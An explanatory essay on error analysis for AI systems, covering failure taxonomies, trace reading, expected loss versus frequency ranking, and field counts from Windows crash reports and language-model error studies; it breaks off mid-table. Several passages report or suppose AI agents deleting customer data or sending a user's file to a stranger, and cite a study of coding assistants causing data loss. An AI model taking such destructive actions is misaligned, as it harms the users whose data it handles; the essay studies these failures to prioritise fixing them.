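# Prioritising error categories when improving AI models, and the rare severe failures this can miss

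## How developers sort AI failures into categories

Error analysis means reading through an AI system's mistakes, sorting them into named groups and counting the mistakes in each group to decide what to improve first. Engineers used it on image classifiers and speech recognisers, and now also use it on chatbots and agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. A team may collect new training data or rebuild a component based on the counts. The method works well when failures fall into a few groups, but less well when the worst failure happens once in a hundred thousand uses, because a modest sample probably won't include it.

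### Terms

A failure, or error, is one occasion on which a system's output or action was wrong or harmful. An error category is a named group of failures that someone has judged to be of the same kind, and a failure taxonomy is the full set of categories for one system, with their definitions. Two people will rarely apply a category the same way from its name alone. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which presents a program that drafts taxonomies from a system's own records, therefore also gives each category a description and a pattern of evidence. One of its categories is premature reasoning truncation, in which an agent stops a chain of steps before reaching a final answer.

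Developers look for failures in traces, each of which is the full record of one run of a system. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (2025) include in a trace every message, tool call and retrieved document between the user's first query and the final response. Husain and Shankar, who have taught error analysis to more than 700 engineers and product managers, warn that vendors of monitoring software define a trace differently, so a hundred traces may involve much more reading at one company than at another.

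A category's frequency can be measured as a share of failures or as a share of all uses, and one can change while the other stays the same. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for working engineers, gives the example of an image classifier with a 10% error rate. Incorrect human labels cause errors on 0.6% of all images, which is 6% of the errors. After the team improves the classifier and its error rate falls to 2%, incorrect labels still cause errors on 0.6% of images, but these are now 30% of the errors.

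Severity is how much harm one failure does. A category's frequency multiplied by its average severity gives its expected loss, the harm its failures do over a period. Concentration is the degree to which a few categories account for most of the failures or most of the expected loss. Even when a system is concentrated by both measures, the categories with the most failures may not be the ones with the most expected loss.

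### The ceiling on what one fix can achieve

Ng gives the example of an app that picks out pictures of cats. Its classifier gets 10% of images wrong, and some of those images show dogs. A colleague proposes a month's work to add outside software that handles dogs better. Ng advises first taking 100 misclassified images from the development set (labelled examples that the team uses to guide its work) and counting how many show dogs.

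If 5 of the 100 misclassified images are dogs, perfecting the system on dogs removes 5% of the errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If 50 are dogs, it could fall to 5%. In general, when the overall error rate is *e* and a category holds a share *s* of the errors, eliminating that category leaves an error rate of *e*(1 − *s*). Ng calls the share a ceiling on how much work on that category can reduce the errors. Categorising 100 images at a minute each takes under two hours and may save a month of work.

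One pass through the errors can test several ideas at once. Ng keeps a spreadsheet with one row per misclassified image, one column per category and a space for comments, and adds columns as new patterns turn up. In the worked example, 8% of the errors are dogs, 43% are great cats such as lions and panthers, and 61% are blurry. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one picture can be both a lion and blurry. Great cats and blurry images alone total 104%, so at least 4 of the 100 pictures must be in both categories, and fixing both problems would gain less than the sum of the maximum gains from fixing each.

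Ng writes that error analysis yields no "rigid mathematical formula" for the top priority, since a developer must also consider how much progress to expect on each category and how much work it would take. Blurry images account for the most errors in his example, but that alone does not make them the top priority. Working on a category with 43% of the errors and an obvious remedy may be better than working on one with 61% and no obvious remedy.

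### Open coding and axial coding

For a cat detector the developer holds an answer key. For a language model that writes to customers there is usually no such key, and the model can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Developers of these applications have borrowed a procedure from qualitative social research, in which the categories grow out of the material. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set it out roughly as follows:

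1. Gather traces that represent how people use the system. A team without users can write or generate queries and run them through the system.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read each trace and write a free note on whatever went wrong. This is open coding.
3. Group similar notes into categories, which is axial coding, and count the failures in each.
4. Go back to more traces, and revise the categories as they come up short.

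The team then chooses what to fix, and reads fresh traces after the change.

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) applies the procedure to an assistant that answers questions from prospective renters. The open notes include an unavailable tour time, an old appointment that the assistant failed to cancel, a list of amenities in one block of text, and a broken link to a floor plan. Axial coding groups the first two under tour scheduling and the last two under formatting. According to the guide, if scheduling accounts for 35% of failures and formatting for 10%, the team knows "exactly where to focus".

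That is much more confident than Ng. Error counts can also hide differences in severity. The formatting category gives an ugly paragraph and a dead link the same weight, though a renter who cannot open the floor plan is surely worse off than one who has to read an ugly paragraph.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, sorted its assistant's failures. The team put conversations into a spreadsheet, one per row, and wrote notes on anything undesirable. A language model drafted categories from the notes, and the team assigned each row to a category and counted the rows in each. Three issues made up over 60% of all problems: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant correctly handled only 33% of requests involving dates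 such as "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for these cases and worked on them, that rose to 95%. Husain worked on the project, so his account is not independent, and the improvement was measured only on dates.

Husain contrasts this bottom-up method with starting from generic measures such as "hallucination" or "toxicity", which often miss faults specific to one product. Another reason not to fix the list in advance is that people work out what they count as a bad answer partly by grading answers, so their criteria change as they read.

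Ng has since applied error analysis to agents. The letter *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* uses the example of a research agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks sources and drafts a report. The developer reads traces of runs that produced poor reports and looks for the step that most often did worse than a person would have. A handful of traces is enough to start. A mature team might review thousands and calculate the percentage of failures that each step contributed to.

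Language models now do part of the sorting. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes a workflow in which a person annotates traces while an agent updates the taxonomy, checks earlier records for each new pattern, and chooses which traces the person should see next. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) goes further, using five language models to categorise failures and merging their categories over repeated rounds.

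A model may not sort failures as a person would. In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, notes from Husain and Shankar's course, Vishal Bakshi (2025) recalls that ChatGPT missed the category "Did not invoke tool" during the lesson. Bakshi recommends checking the model's categories by assigning the failure notes to them by hand. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend that a person annotate at least the first 30 traces without an agent's help, because its early suggestions can bias the person's judgement.

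### One failure per trace

Mistakes in a long run can cause further mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that makes a wrong plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and then misreads the result. A reader can see four defects, but if the wrong plan caused all the later work to be done in the wrong module, Jarmak counts only the planning error. Under this first-upstream-failure rule, developers record for each trace the earliest failure that materially changed the run's path to success.

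The argument for the rule is that later steps may be reasonable given the output of earlier ones. Counting every symptom would also give extra weight to long runs and to agents that keep going after they can no longer succeed. To decide whether a step qualifies, Jarmak asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If not, the step is a plausible cause. If it could have, the step is probably a symptom, or the trace records too little to tell, in which case the cause should stay unresolved.

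In 2018 Ng proposed an experiment for finding which component caused an error in a system built from a chain of them. The developer replaces the first component's output with a perfect one made by hand and runs the rest of the chain. If the final answer is now right, the developer attributes the error to the first component; otherwise, the developer moves on to the next. Someone reading an agent's trace usually has to imagine what such a rerun would produce.

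Picking out the upstream failure is already a judgement about causes, so it conflicts a little with open coding as the course teaches it. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course*, passes on the advice to note the failure and leave root causes for later. Husain and Shankar suggest a simpler version for beginners, who can note the first failure they observe.

Published studies also apply different versions of the rule. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed agent traces, records the first unsuccessful subtask and ignores slips that the agent corrects without harm to the outcome. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a language model reads the records of each failed run and must identify the single most important problem. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. This rule changed the label on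 one run they re-examined, which an earlier dataset had attributed to an early step. The agent had got past that step by switching tools, and the run failed because it later invented a file path.

How much the rule leaves out is clear from the same study, because the annotators marked every failure before they chose the critical one.

| System | Failed traces | All failures marked | Left out by counting one per trace |
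|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 295 | 251 |
| Flash (cloud incident diagnosis) | 42 | 55 | 13 |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 39 | 52 | 13 |

The single count leaves out 85% of the marked failures for Magentic-One and about a quarter for each of the other two. Many of these will be consequences of the recorded failure, which the rule is meant to exclude. But the rule also excludes unrelated failures. For example, an agent might misread a date at step 3 and then, for unrelated reasons, send a customer's file to a stranger at step 40. If the date error was enough to spoil the task, the count would include that error but not the disclosure of private data. A rule to record the most important problem might well have caught the disclosure.

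Husain and Shankar let annotators tag all independent failures where feasible. Jarmak also permits extra descriptive tags but leaves them out of the frequency count, so a team that plans from the count alone will not see them.

Reading traces is slow, taking an average of 20 to 24 minutes per trace in Barke and colleagues' study, or 62.5 hours for 170 traces, compared with a minute per image in Ng's example. But people can label traces consistently. When three people separately labelled 30 traces, their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a model instead saved time but was less accurate. With GPT-5 and the paper's diagnostic aids, the best configurations matched the human choice of category in 46% to 66% of traces, depending on the system.

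### How many traces to read

The usual advice is to read about 100 traces and to continue until new traces stop revealing new categories or changing existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Husain and Shankar treat 100 as a minimum and advise readers to continue as long as they are still learning. Bakshi reports that 100 is not a strict rule and is mainly meant to show that 10 or 15 traces are too few. Jarmak calls it an "unmeasured protocol choice", which seems fair.

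Authors also differ in what they count to reach 100. Ng counts only errors, and says 100 of them give "a very good sense" of the major sources, while 20 give a rough one. Husain and Shankar count traces, many of which may contain no failure. If one trace in five fails, 100 traces contain 20 failures, enough for only a rough sense by Ng's guideline. Developers of better systems need to collect more examples. Ng calculates that at a 5% error rate, it takes about 2,000 examples to find 100 errors.

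The choice of traces matters as much as their number. Besides random sampling, Husain and Shankar suggest looking at unusually long or slow runs, user complaints, and small clusters of unusual queries, which they would oversample. In their newer procedure, an agent searches the remaining traces for likely instances of failures that the person has already described. These methods find more failures per hour of reading, but the resulting percentages no longer estimate how often each category occurs in use, and searching for known failures may not reveal new kinds. Jarmak therefore uses the first hundred traces to build a vocabulary and wants a separate sample for estimating rates. She would include apparent successes whose results nobody verified, since a pool of known failures contains only what existing checks already catch.

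Even a perfect count of errors would not settle what to fix. In another of Ng's examples, classifier A is more accurate than classifier B but occasionally shows pornographic images to people who asked for cats. Ng considers A unacceptable and advises changing the measure to penalise such images heavily. The developer in this example already knows about the rare failure and only has to decide how much it matters. But if a failure never appeared among the hundred traces, it is not in the spreadsheet, and a heavier penalty cannot raise its priority. This leaves open how often the most frequent category is also the most harmful, and what a team can do about categories missing from its sample.

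## The arithmetic of choosing what to fix first

A count of failures shows which categories occur most often, but a developer who wants to reduce harm also needs to know how much harm each failure does. Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, combined the two in a measure called risk exposure, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. He advised managers to rank a project's problems by this measure, which is also known as expected loss.

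### Expected loss and the value of a fix

Suppose a category causes *f* failures a month, each costing *s* on average. Its expected loss is *f* × *s* a month. The cost can be in money, hours of clean-up or any other unit, provided the team uses the same unit for every category. If a fix takes *c* days of work and removes a fraction *r* of the category's failures, its value is

*f* × *s* × *r* ÷ *c*,

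which is the expected loss removed per day of work. Setting *r* to 1 gives a ceiling like Ng's, but measured in harm instead of errors.

Boehm gives the example of software for a $20 million satellite experiment. There is a 40% chance that the software contains an error that would destroy the experiment, so the expected loss is $8 million. Helping the programmers adopt better methods would cost nothing extra and cut the chance to 10%, leaving an expected loss of $2 million. Hiring a contractor to check the software would cut the chance to 4%, leaving an expected loss of $800,000, or $1.3 million including the contractor's $500,000 fee. The contractor is the better choice because this total is still below $2 million.

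Ranking by frequency gives the same order as ranking by value if failures in every category are about equally severe, the fixes cost about the same and work about equally well, and no fix affects another category. Even if severity, cost and effectiveness differ, a category that is ten times as frequent as another still ranks higher by value unless the other is more than ten times better on those three factors combined.

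Fixes often aren't independent. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, point out that giving a language model a Python interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates at once. They therefore treat the choice as a covering problem, in which a team picks a limited number of fixes that together remove the largest share of failures. If two fixes address the same category, only the more effective one counts for that category. They weight each category by its share of failures, but a team could use its share of expected loss in the same formula.

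### A worked example

An imaginary office assistant answers questions about a company's accounts and can edit its customer records. It fails 10,000 times a month, in four ways. One unit of harm is the trouble that one formatting error causes.

| Category | Failures a month | Share of failures | Cost of each | Expected loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting errors | 6,000 | 60% | 1 | 6,000 | 4.6% |
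| Wrong figures | 3,000 | 30% | 5 | 15,000 | 11.5% |
| Misread requests | 990 | 9.9% | 10 | 9,900 | 7.6% |
| Deletions of customer data | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 76.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | | 130,900 | 100% |

A team that prioritises by frequency will start with formatting errors and wrong figures, which make up 90% of the failures but only 16% of the loss. Removing every formatting error would cut failures by 60% but the loss by less than 5%, while removing the ten deletions would barely change the error rate but would cut the loss by 76%. Deletions account for more of the loss, even though formatting errors are 600 times as frequent, because each deletion causes 10,000 times as much loss as a formatting error.

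The deletions may still not be the first thing to work on. Suppose one day's work on the assistant's instructions would remove 90% of formatting errors, while a confirmation step that prevents 80% of deletions would take 20 days to build. The first fix removes 5,400 of monthly loss per day of work and the second removes 4,000, so the formatting fix should go first. This delays the confirmation step by a day, which adds about 2,700 to the total loss, whereas building the confirmation step first would delay the formatting fix by 20 days and add 3,600.

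Overlapping causes can also change the order. If four of the ten deletions happened because the assistant misread a request, stopping all misreading would save 49,900 a month, although the table gives misread requests an expected loss of only 9,900. A team that records only the first upstream failure would file those four deletions under misread requests, raising the average loss per misread request from 10 to about 50.

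The costs in this example are invented, but agents do delete data. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures by coding assistants, reports data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it collected. This figure doesn't measure how often an assistant deletes something in ordinary use.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share that the largest *k* categories hold. A team can list the categories from largest to smallest and add up their shares, which gives a cumulative curve. Engineers often draw this curve above a bar chart of the categories and call the result a Pareto chart. For the office assistant, the cumulative shares are 60%, 90%, 99.9% and 100% for failures, and 76%, 88%, 95% and 100% for expected loss.

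Both curves rise steeply. The Gini index, which is 0 when all categories are equal and approaches 1 when one category accounts for everything, is 0.50 for failures and 0.55 for loss. By this measure, failures and loss are about equally concentrated, but the category with the most failures accounts for the least loss, and the one with the fewest failures accounts for the most loss.

The share of errors in the top *k* categories also depends on how many categories there are. If all categories are equally common, any two hold 50% of errors when there are four categories, but only 10% when there are twenty. For planning, Arbuzov and colleagues approximate the share of the top *k* out of *K* categories as ln *k* ÷ ln *K*. With 17 categories, that gives about 57% for the top five and 81% for the top ten. If each category's frequency were instead proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law),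 the top five would hold 66%. A team with its own error counts doesn't need the approximation.

Small samples make failures look more concentrated in a few categories than they are, because sorting puts the categories that happen to be largest first. Rick Wicklin of the software company SAS shows this with 40 defective components and six causes of failure, using a method that Wilkinson proposed in 2006. Contamination accounts for 17 of the defects and oxide defects for 10. If all six causes were equally likely, each would average fewer than seven defects, but by chance alone the largest category would usually contain between 8 and 13, and the second largest between 7 and 10. Contamination is clearly more common than chance would explain. Oxide defects are at the top of the range expected by chance, and Wicklin suggests gathering more data before spending money on them. A team whose 100 traces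 contain only 20 failures has even less reason to trust the order of its categories.

### Splitting and merging categories

A team can change its ranking of errors just by dividing them into different categories. If the office assistant's developers split formatting errors into six categories with 1,000 failures each, such as broken links and badly laid-out tables, wrong figures become the most frequent category. The top two categories then account for 40% of the failures instead of 90%.

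Statisticians have met this problem when ranking causes of death. In *A method for deriving leading causes of death*, Becker, Silvi and colleagues compare two lists for western Europe in 2001. Cancer was the leading cause for both sexes when all cancers were in one category, with 31% of deaths among men and 23% among women. When each site in the body had its own category, cancers took four of the top ten places for men and three for women. Two lists that sorted the same US deaths from 2021 also had different leading causes. Heart disease came first on the national statistics office's list, which has 52 categories, and COVID-19 came first on the World Health Organization's, which has 65, according to *Dashboard With Bump Charts to Visualize the Changes in the Rankings* (2023).

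Categories can be deliberately grouped so that a few of them account for much of the total. Becker and colleagues recommend grouping causes of death so that the top five account for 40–50% of deaths. This makes the list useful, but it also means that the top five's share depends partly on how people chose to group the causes.

Ranking by expected loss has the same problem. If the developers split deletions into ten kinds, one for each type of record, each kind has an expected loss of 10,000, and wrong figures move into first place with 15,000. Merging categories can do more damage. Suppose the team merges misread requests and deletions into "wrong actions", with 1,000 failures and an average loss of about 110 per failure. It then finds a fix that removes all 990 misread requests, which are 99% of the failures in the merged category. The formula for the value of a fix assumes that the removed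 failures are of average severity, so it would put the reduction in loss at about 109,000, when the real reduction is 9,900.

The most practical approach is probably to group errors by the fix they need, so that each category holds what one fix would remove. Ng says the most helpful categories are those a developer has an idea for improving. Becker and colleagues likewise want causes of death grouped with control measures in mind. There is little reason to split deletions by type of record if one confirmation step would stop them all, or to merge them with misread requests if the fixes are different. Two developers with different ideas for fixes will still draw different categories.

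Every list also needs an "other" category for failures that fit nowhere else. In the American death statistics, a new disease counted in such a category could grow without appearing in the ranking. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, suggest giving this category its own probability, which covers even scenarios that nobody has thought of. Shrinking the category by reading more failures may be slow. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that finding five more kinds of failure requires observing roughly 15 times as many failures, if the number of known kinds grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. They assume this growth rule, and nobody has yet tested it by tracking the discovery of new kinds of failure within a single deployed system.

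### Why average severity is hard to estimate

When all failures in a category cost about the same, a handful of cases is enough to estimate the average. The average is much harder to estimate when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few failures cost far more than the rest and make up much of the total. Suppose the company can restore the data after 90% of deletions, at a cost of 1,000 each, but cannot after the other 10%, which cost 91,000 each. The average cost per deletion is still 10,000. But in about a third of months with ten deletions, the company will be able to restore the data every time. The team would then estimate the category's expected monthly loss at 10,000, below the 15,000 for wrong figures, and would work on the wrong category.

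Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much of an average comes from cases larger than any yet observed. He assumes a power law, in which the chance of a cost above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. After *n* cases, the hidden share of the true mean is on average about

Γ(2 − 1/α) × *n*^(1/α − 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here is always between about 0.89 and 1. At an α of 1.15, which roughly matches the rule that 20% of cases hold 80% of the total, the formula gives a hidden share of about 70% after 10 cases, 52% after 100 and 38% after 1,000. With an α of 2, it is 28% after 10 cases and under 3% after 1,000.

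With the same α of 1.15, more than 90% of individual outcomes are better than the true mean, according to *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013). A developer who investigates a few deletions will therefore mostly find ones that did less damage than average. Most samples underestimate the average loss, although the observed average is technically unbiased because an occasional sample contains an enormous loss and overshoots. In Taleb's simulation with an α of 1.25 and 1,000 cases, the observed average was too low about 80% of the time.

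The gap between the observed and true averages can be large in real data. For deaths in wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses a fitted model to estimate that the true mean is almost three times the observed one when smaller wars are included. A team with ten deletions can't estimate α well, and it would take measured severity distributions to show whether AI failures have such heavy tails. But the formula does show that a low average from a few cases is weak evidence that a category's true average severity is low.

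### The case for counting

These difficulties are a good argument for ranking by frequency. Kaplan and Garrick describe frequency as a "hard" measurable number. Severity is usually a judgement, and people differ on it. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2015) examined groups of duplicate bug reports from three large software projects, leaving out reports with the default label "normal". About 51% of the groups had inconsistent severity labels, although a manual check found that 95% of groups described a single problem.

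People's severity ratings can also change over time. Security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 59 of its users to rate the same vulnerabilities again after nine months, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Some disagreement is reasonable, because one vulnerability can allow several kinds of attack. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an organisation that scores only the most damaging attack, while others may combine them all in one score. Anyone scoring an error category whose failures range from trivial to disastrous has to make the same choice.

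Ranking by frequency also involves a judgement about severity, because it treats every failure as equally bad. Boehm complained that teams often give all errors equal weight and so spend too much testing effort on trivial ones. A rough estimate of severity is enough if a large mistake in it would not change the ranking. In the worked example, deletions have the highest expected loss as long as they cost more than 1,500 each on average, so the estimate of 10,000 could be more than six times too high without changing the order. Boehm checks his satellite example the same way and finds that the contractor remains the better choice until the fee exceeds $1.2 million. If the order does depend on an uncertain number, he advises paying for better information. For the office assistant, this could mean working out the full cost of a few past deletions.

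Frequency estimates are also much less reliable for rare categories. If we randomly sampled 100 of the assistant's failures, there would be about a 90% chance of finding no deletions.

A team that weights errors by severity can still understate the severe ones if its scale is too narrow. In an example from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a financial firm gives a critical failure a weight of 3 and a high-severity failure a weight of 2. Its credit assistant has one of each in 100,000 requests, for a total of 5, and its customer chatbot has two high-severity failures in 500,000 requests, for a total of 4. The credit assistant gets a warning and the chatbot does not, but the weights contribute little to the gap between them. The fivefold difference in requests matters far more, and the firm also puts the credit assistant in a higher risk class. With a weight of 3, the office assistant's ten deletions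 would count as much as 30 formatting errors, instead of 100,000.

Boehm's shortcut of rating both probability and loss from 0 to 10 has a similar weakness. If formatting errors score 10 for probability and 1 for loss, and deletions score 1 for probability and 10 for loss, their products are equal, although the expected loss from deletions is almost 17 times as large. Risk priority numbers, a common engineering score, also multiply such ratings. Estimating each loss to the nearest power of ten is crude but seems better, because it keeps the large differences.

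### Severity as a limit

Even with accurate estimates of damage, some people object to multiplying them by frequency. Ten deletions have the same expected loss as 100,000 formatting errors, but many companies would much rather have the formatting errors. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates rare disasters with frequent small losses. They prefer a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. The curve distinguishes these cases where an average doesn't, but it doesn't rank them, so a team still needs a rule for choosing what to fix first.

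One such rule is to set a limit on severe failures and optimise everything else within it. Ng explains the idea with three classifiers. The first is 90% accurate and takes 80 milliseconds, the second is 92% accurate and takes 95, and the third is 95% accurate and takes 1,500. He considers it unnatural to combine accuracy and running time in one formula, so he sets a limit of 100 milliseconds and picks the second, the most accurate classifier that meets it. Running time is a "satisficing" metric, which only has to be good enough, and accuracy is the "optimizing" metric. For a voice-activated speaker, he suggests minimising how often it fails to respond to its name while allowing at most one false activation every 24 hours.

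The office assistant's developers could decide to allow at most one deletion a month. They now have ten, so they would work on deletions until they met the limit, and then rank the other categories by expected loss. Wrong figures account for 49% of the remaining loss, misread requests for 32% and formatting errors for 19%. The limit also applies to later changes. Suppose a new version would halve the monthly loss from wrong figures, reducing it by 7,500, but raise deletions from one a month to three. A team that compared expected losses would reject this version if it estimated the loss per deletion at 10,000, but accept it if it had seen only minor deletions and estimated 1,000. Under the limit, the team would reject it in both cases, so the decision would no longer depend on the loss per deletion, which is the hardest number to estimate.

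Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about severity. A limit of zero may be impossible to meet, in which case the team never gets to fixing the wrong figures. If the limit is loose, a team that treats it as good enough gets no credit for reducing deletions further, even though one deletion a month still costs 10,000 on average, slightly more than all the misread requests. The team could avoid this by keeping deletions in the ranking after it has met the limit.

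Checking whether the assistant meets the limit takes longer than setting it. If the true rate is two deletions a month, about one month in seven will have none, so a month without deletions is weak evidence that the assistant complies.

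## Field counts: when a few categories hold most failures

The office assistant is imaginary, so its figures don't show how concentrated real failures are. The longest record of real failures comes from ordinary software, where Microsoft has counted crashes automatically since 1999.

### Windows Error Reporting

*Debugging in the (Very) Large*, by Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, describes Windows Error Reporting after ten years of use, when about a billion computers ran it. When a program crashed or froze, the system asked the user for permission and sent Microsoft a short report. The paper distinguishes an error, a single event, from a bug, a fault in the code that may cause millions of errors.

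Nobody could read so many reports, so software sorted them into "buckets". Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports caused by one bug and no others. The user's computer first sorted each report by the program, the part of it that failed and the position of the failing instruction. If Microsoft needed more detail, the computer also sent some of the contents of its memory, and a program used about 500 rules to identify the code most likely to have caused the failure. Programmers then started with the largest buckets. Glerum and colleagues wanted them to fix the bugs that affected the most users, rather than those the loudest customers complained about.

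In 2002 Microsoft's chief executive said that about 20% of bugs caused 80% of errors and that 1% caused half (quoted in Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018, *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*). Glerum and colleagues reported similar figures for a test version of Office 2010 that 9,000 people inside Microsoft had installed. Half of the reports came from 0.3% of the buckets for Word, 0.6% for Outlook and PowerPoint, and 1.9% for Excel. The last quarter of the reports was spread across 88% to 93% of the buckets. Across all of Windows Vista, the 500 largest buckets held 65% of reports.

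Buckets don't correspond exactly to bugs. In PowerPoint, 31% of reports were in an extra bucket for a bug that already had one, and another 6% were alone in their bucket. These extra buckets increase the total, so the percentages probably understate how many bugs were responsible. Glerum and colleagues assumed that every report alone in its bucket was misplaced, because in their experience real bugs always turn up more than once. That is reasonable with a billion computers, but a team that reads a few hundred traces can't assume the same, since a failure it has seen only once may be real and serious.

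### Fixing the commonest errors first

Glerum and colleagues also argue that ranking by frequency corrects itself. Once programmers fix the most frequent errors, reports of them stop arriving, "bringing the remaining errors to the forefront". Sorting mistakes also matter less, because if two bugs share a bucket and programmers fix only one, reports of the other keep coming until somebody notices it. If this is right, programmers will eventually get to the rare failures, after they have fixed the more common ones.

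One supplier of Windows components started using error reports in May 2007 and dealt with its 20 most reported problems within 30 days. Within five months, its share of the crashes in the core of Windows had halved, from 7.6% to 3.8%. After Microsoft released the first major update to Vista, the share of reports in the 500 largest buckets fell from 65% to 58%, so smaller buckets made up more of the total. Programmers also found bugs that had been in Windows and Office for more than five years and were too rare to reproduce in a laboratory.

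The argument works less well for the office assistant. Suppose its developers eliminate all the formatting errors and wrong figures. Of the 1,000 failures left each month, 990 are misread requests and 10 are deletions of customer data. The deletions have gone from 0.1% of failures to 1%, but they are still the smallest category and would rank first only after the developers had fixed the misread requests too. A random sample of 100 failures would contain no deletions about 37% of the time.

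The expected loss from waiting depends on how long the three earlier fixes take. If each takes a month, the assistant deletes data 30 times before they are finished, for an expected loss of 300,000. That is almost ten times what the three fixes together save in a month. If each takes a day, the expected loss is about 10,000, and the delay matters much less.

The queue may also never empty, because new versions bring new errors. Crashes caused by most kinds of driver (software that connects Windows to a device or service) fell every year between 2004 and 2006, but those caused by antivirus drivers did not. Glerum and colleagues blame the constant pressure on antivirus companies to add features and rewrite their software. If a developer often changes the language model underneath a product, new common failures could likewise keep moving ahead of the deletions in the queue.

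Microsoft could find rare bugs more easily than most AI developers can. A bug that crashes one computer in a million each year will cause 1,000 crashes a year across a billion computers, and the software will sort them without anyone reading them. The assistant's developers have only a few deletions to find, and they have to read the traces to find them.

### Doubts about the 80:20 rule

Software engineers often repeat a different version of the rule, that 20% of a program's files contain 80% of its defects. This version is about where bugs are in the code, whereas Microsoft's figures are about how often each bug causes an error, so either could be true without the other.

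Earlier studies supported the version about files, but each covered only one to three systems, all from the telecoms industry. They also counted a defect fixed in several files as several defects. Walkinshaw and Minku examined 100 active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched the programmers' notes for bug fixes and checked 500 of the matching notes by hand to confirm that they described real fixes.

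When Walkinshaw and Minku counted as the earlier studies had, the 80/20 rule held up well. In the median project, the most frequently fixed 20% of files accounted for 78% of fixes. But most fixes changed more than one file, and fewer than half of the other files in these fixes were among the top 20%. When they counted every file that a fix touched, 80% of the fixes involved 32% of the files in the median project, and at least 47% in a quarter of the projects.

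Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that many of the most frequently fixed files aren't especially faulty, and that programmers have to adjust them when repairing other parts of the program that depend on them. They haven't tested this yet, but it would apply to agents too. If every run passes through the same planning component, that component may appear in most failed runs without having caused them.

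The share of defects in the largest few categories can also depend on whether a team sorts defects by symptom or by cause. Goruslu (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, did both for 374 defects at a company that makes web systems for government, finance and healthcare. Language models proposed the classifications, which Goruslu and senior managers checked.

The defects were spread widely over eleven types of symptom. Crashes and unhandled errors were the largest type, with 56 defects, or 15%. The next six types had between 39 and 48 each, and it took seven types to cover 80% of the defects. The same defects were much more concentrated by cause. Three of the 18 cause categories, all kinds of coding mistake, accounted for 68% of the causes, while the three most common symptoms covered only 40% of the defects.

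The symptom of a defect doesn't always show how to fix it. In one of Goruslu's examples, users couldn't search for information they had just entered because whoever installed the database had left out its search component. The code was fine, so a team that grouped this defect with other search failures might have spent its time reviewing the wrong thing. Checking the installation would have prevented the problem.

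Goruslu counts each defect once, however many users ran into it, so these percentages aren't comparable with Microsoft's. The company had only seven performance defects. If one of them slowed every page for every user, it could have caused most of the company's errors while making up 0.3% of its defects.

### Errors of language models

A language model's wrong answer can't be traced to a failing instruction, so someone has to judge what went wrong. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used another language model to make this judgement. ErrorMap is their method for sorting errors, and ErrorAtlas is the list of categories it produced.

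In the method's first stage, the analysing model receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. In the second stage, a model groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it processes more batches, and assigns each error to one category. It can then divide each category in the same way.

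Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets, which included medical questions, programming, tables and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and arrived at 17 categories. The table shows the ten largest, and includes results for three benchmarks of difficult exam and mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

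| Category | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | 3% |
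| Counting error | 4.7% | 5% |
| Remaining seven categories | 15.3% | 6% |

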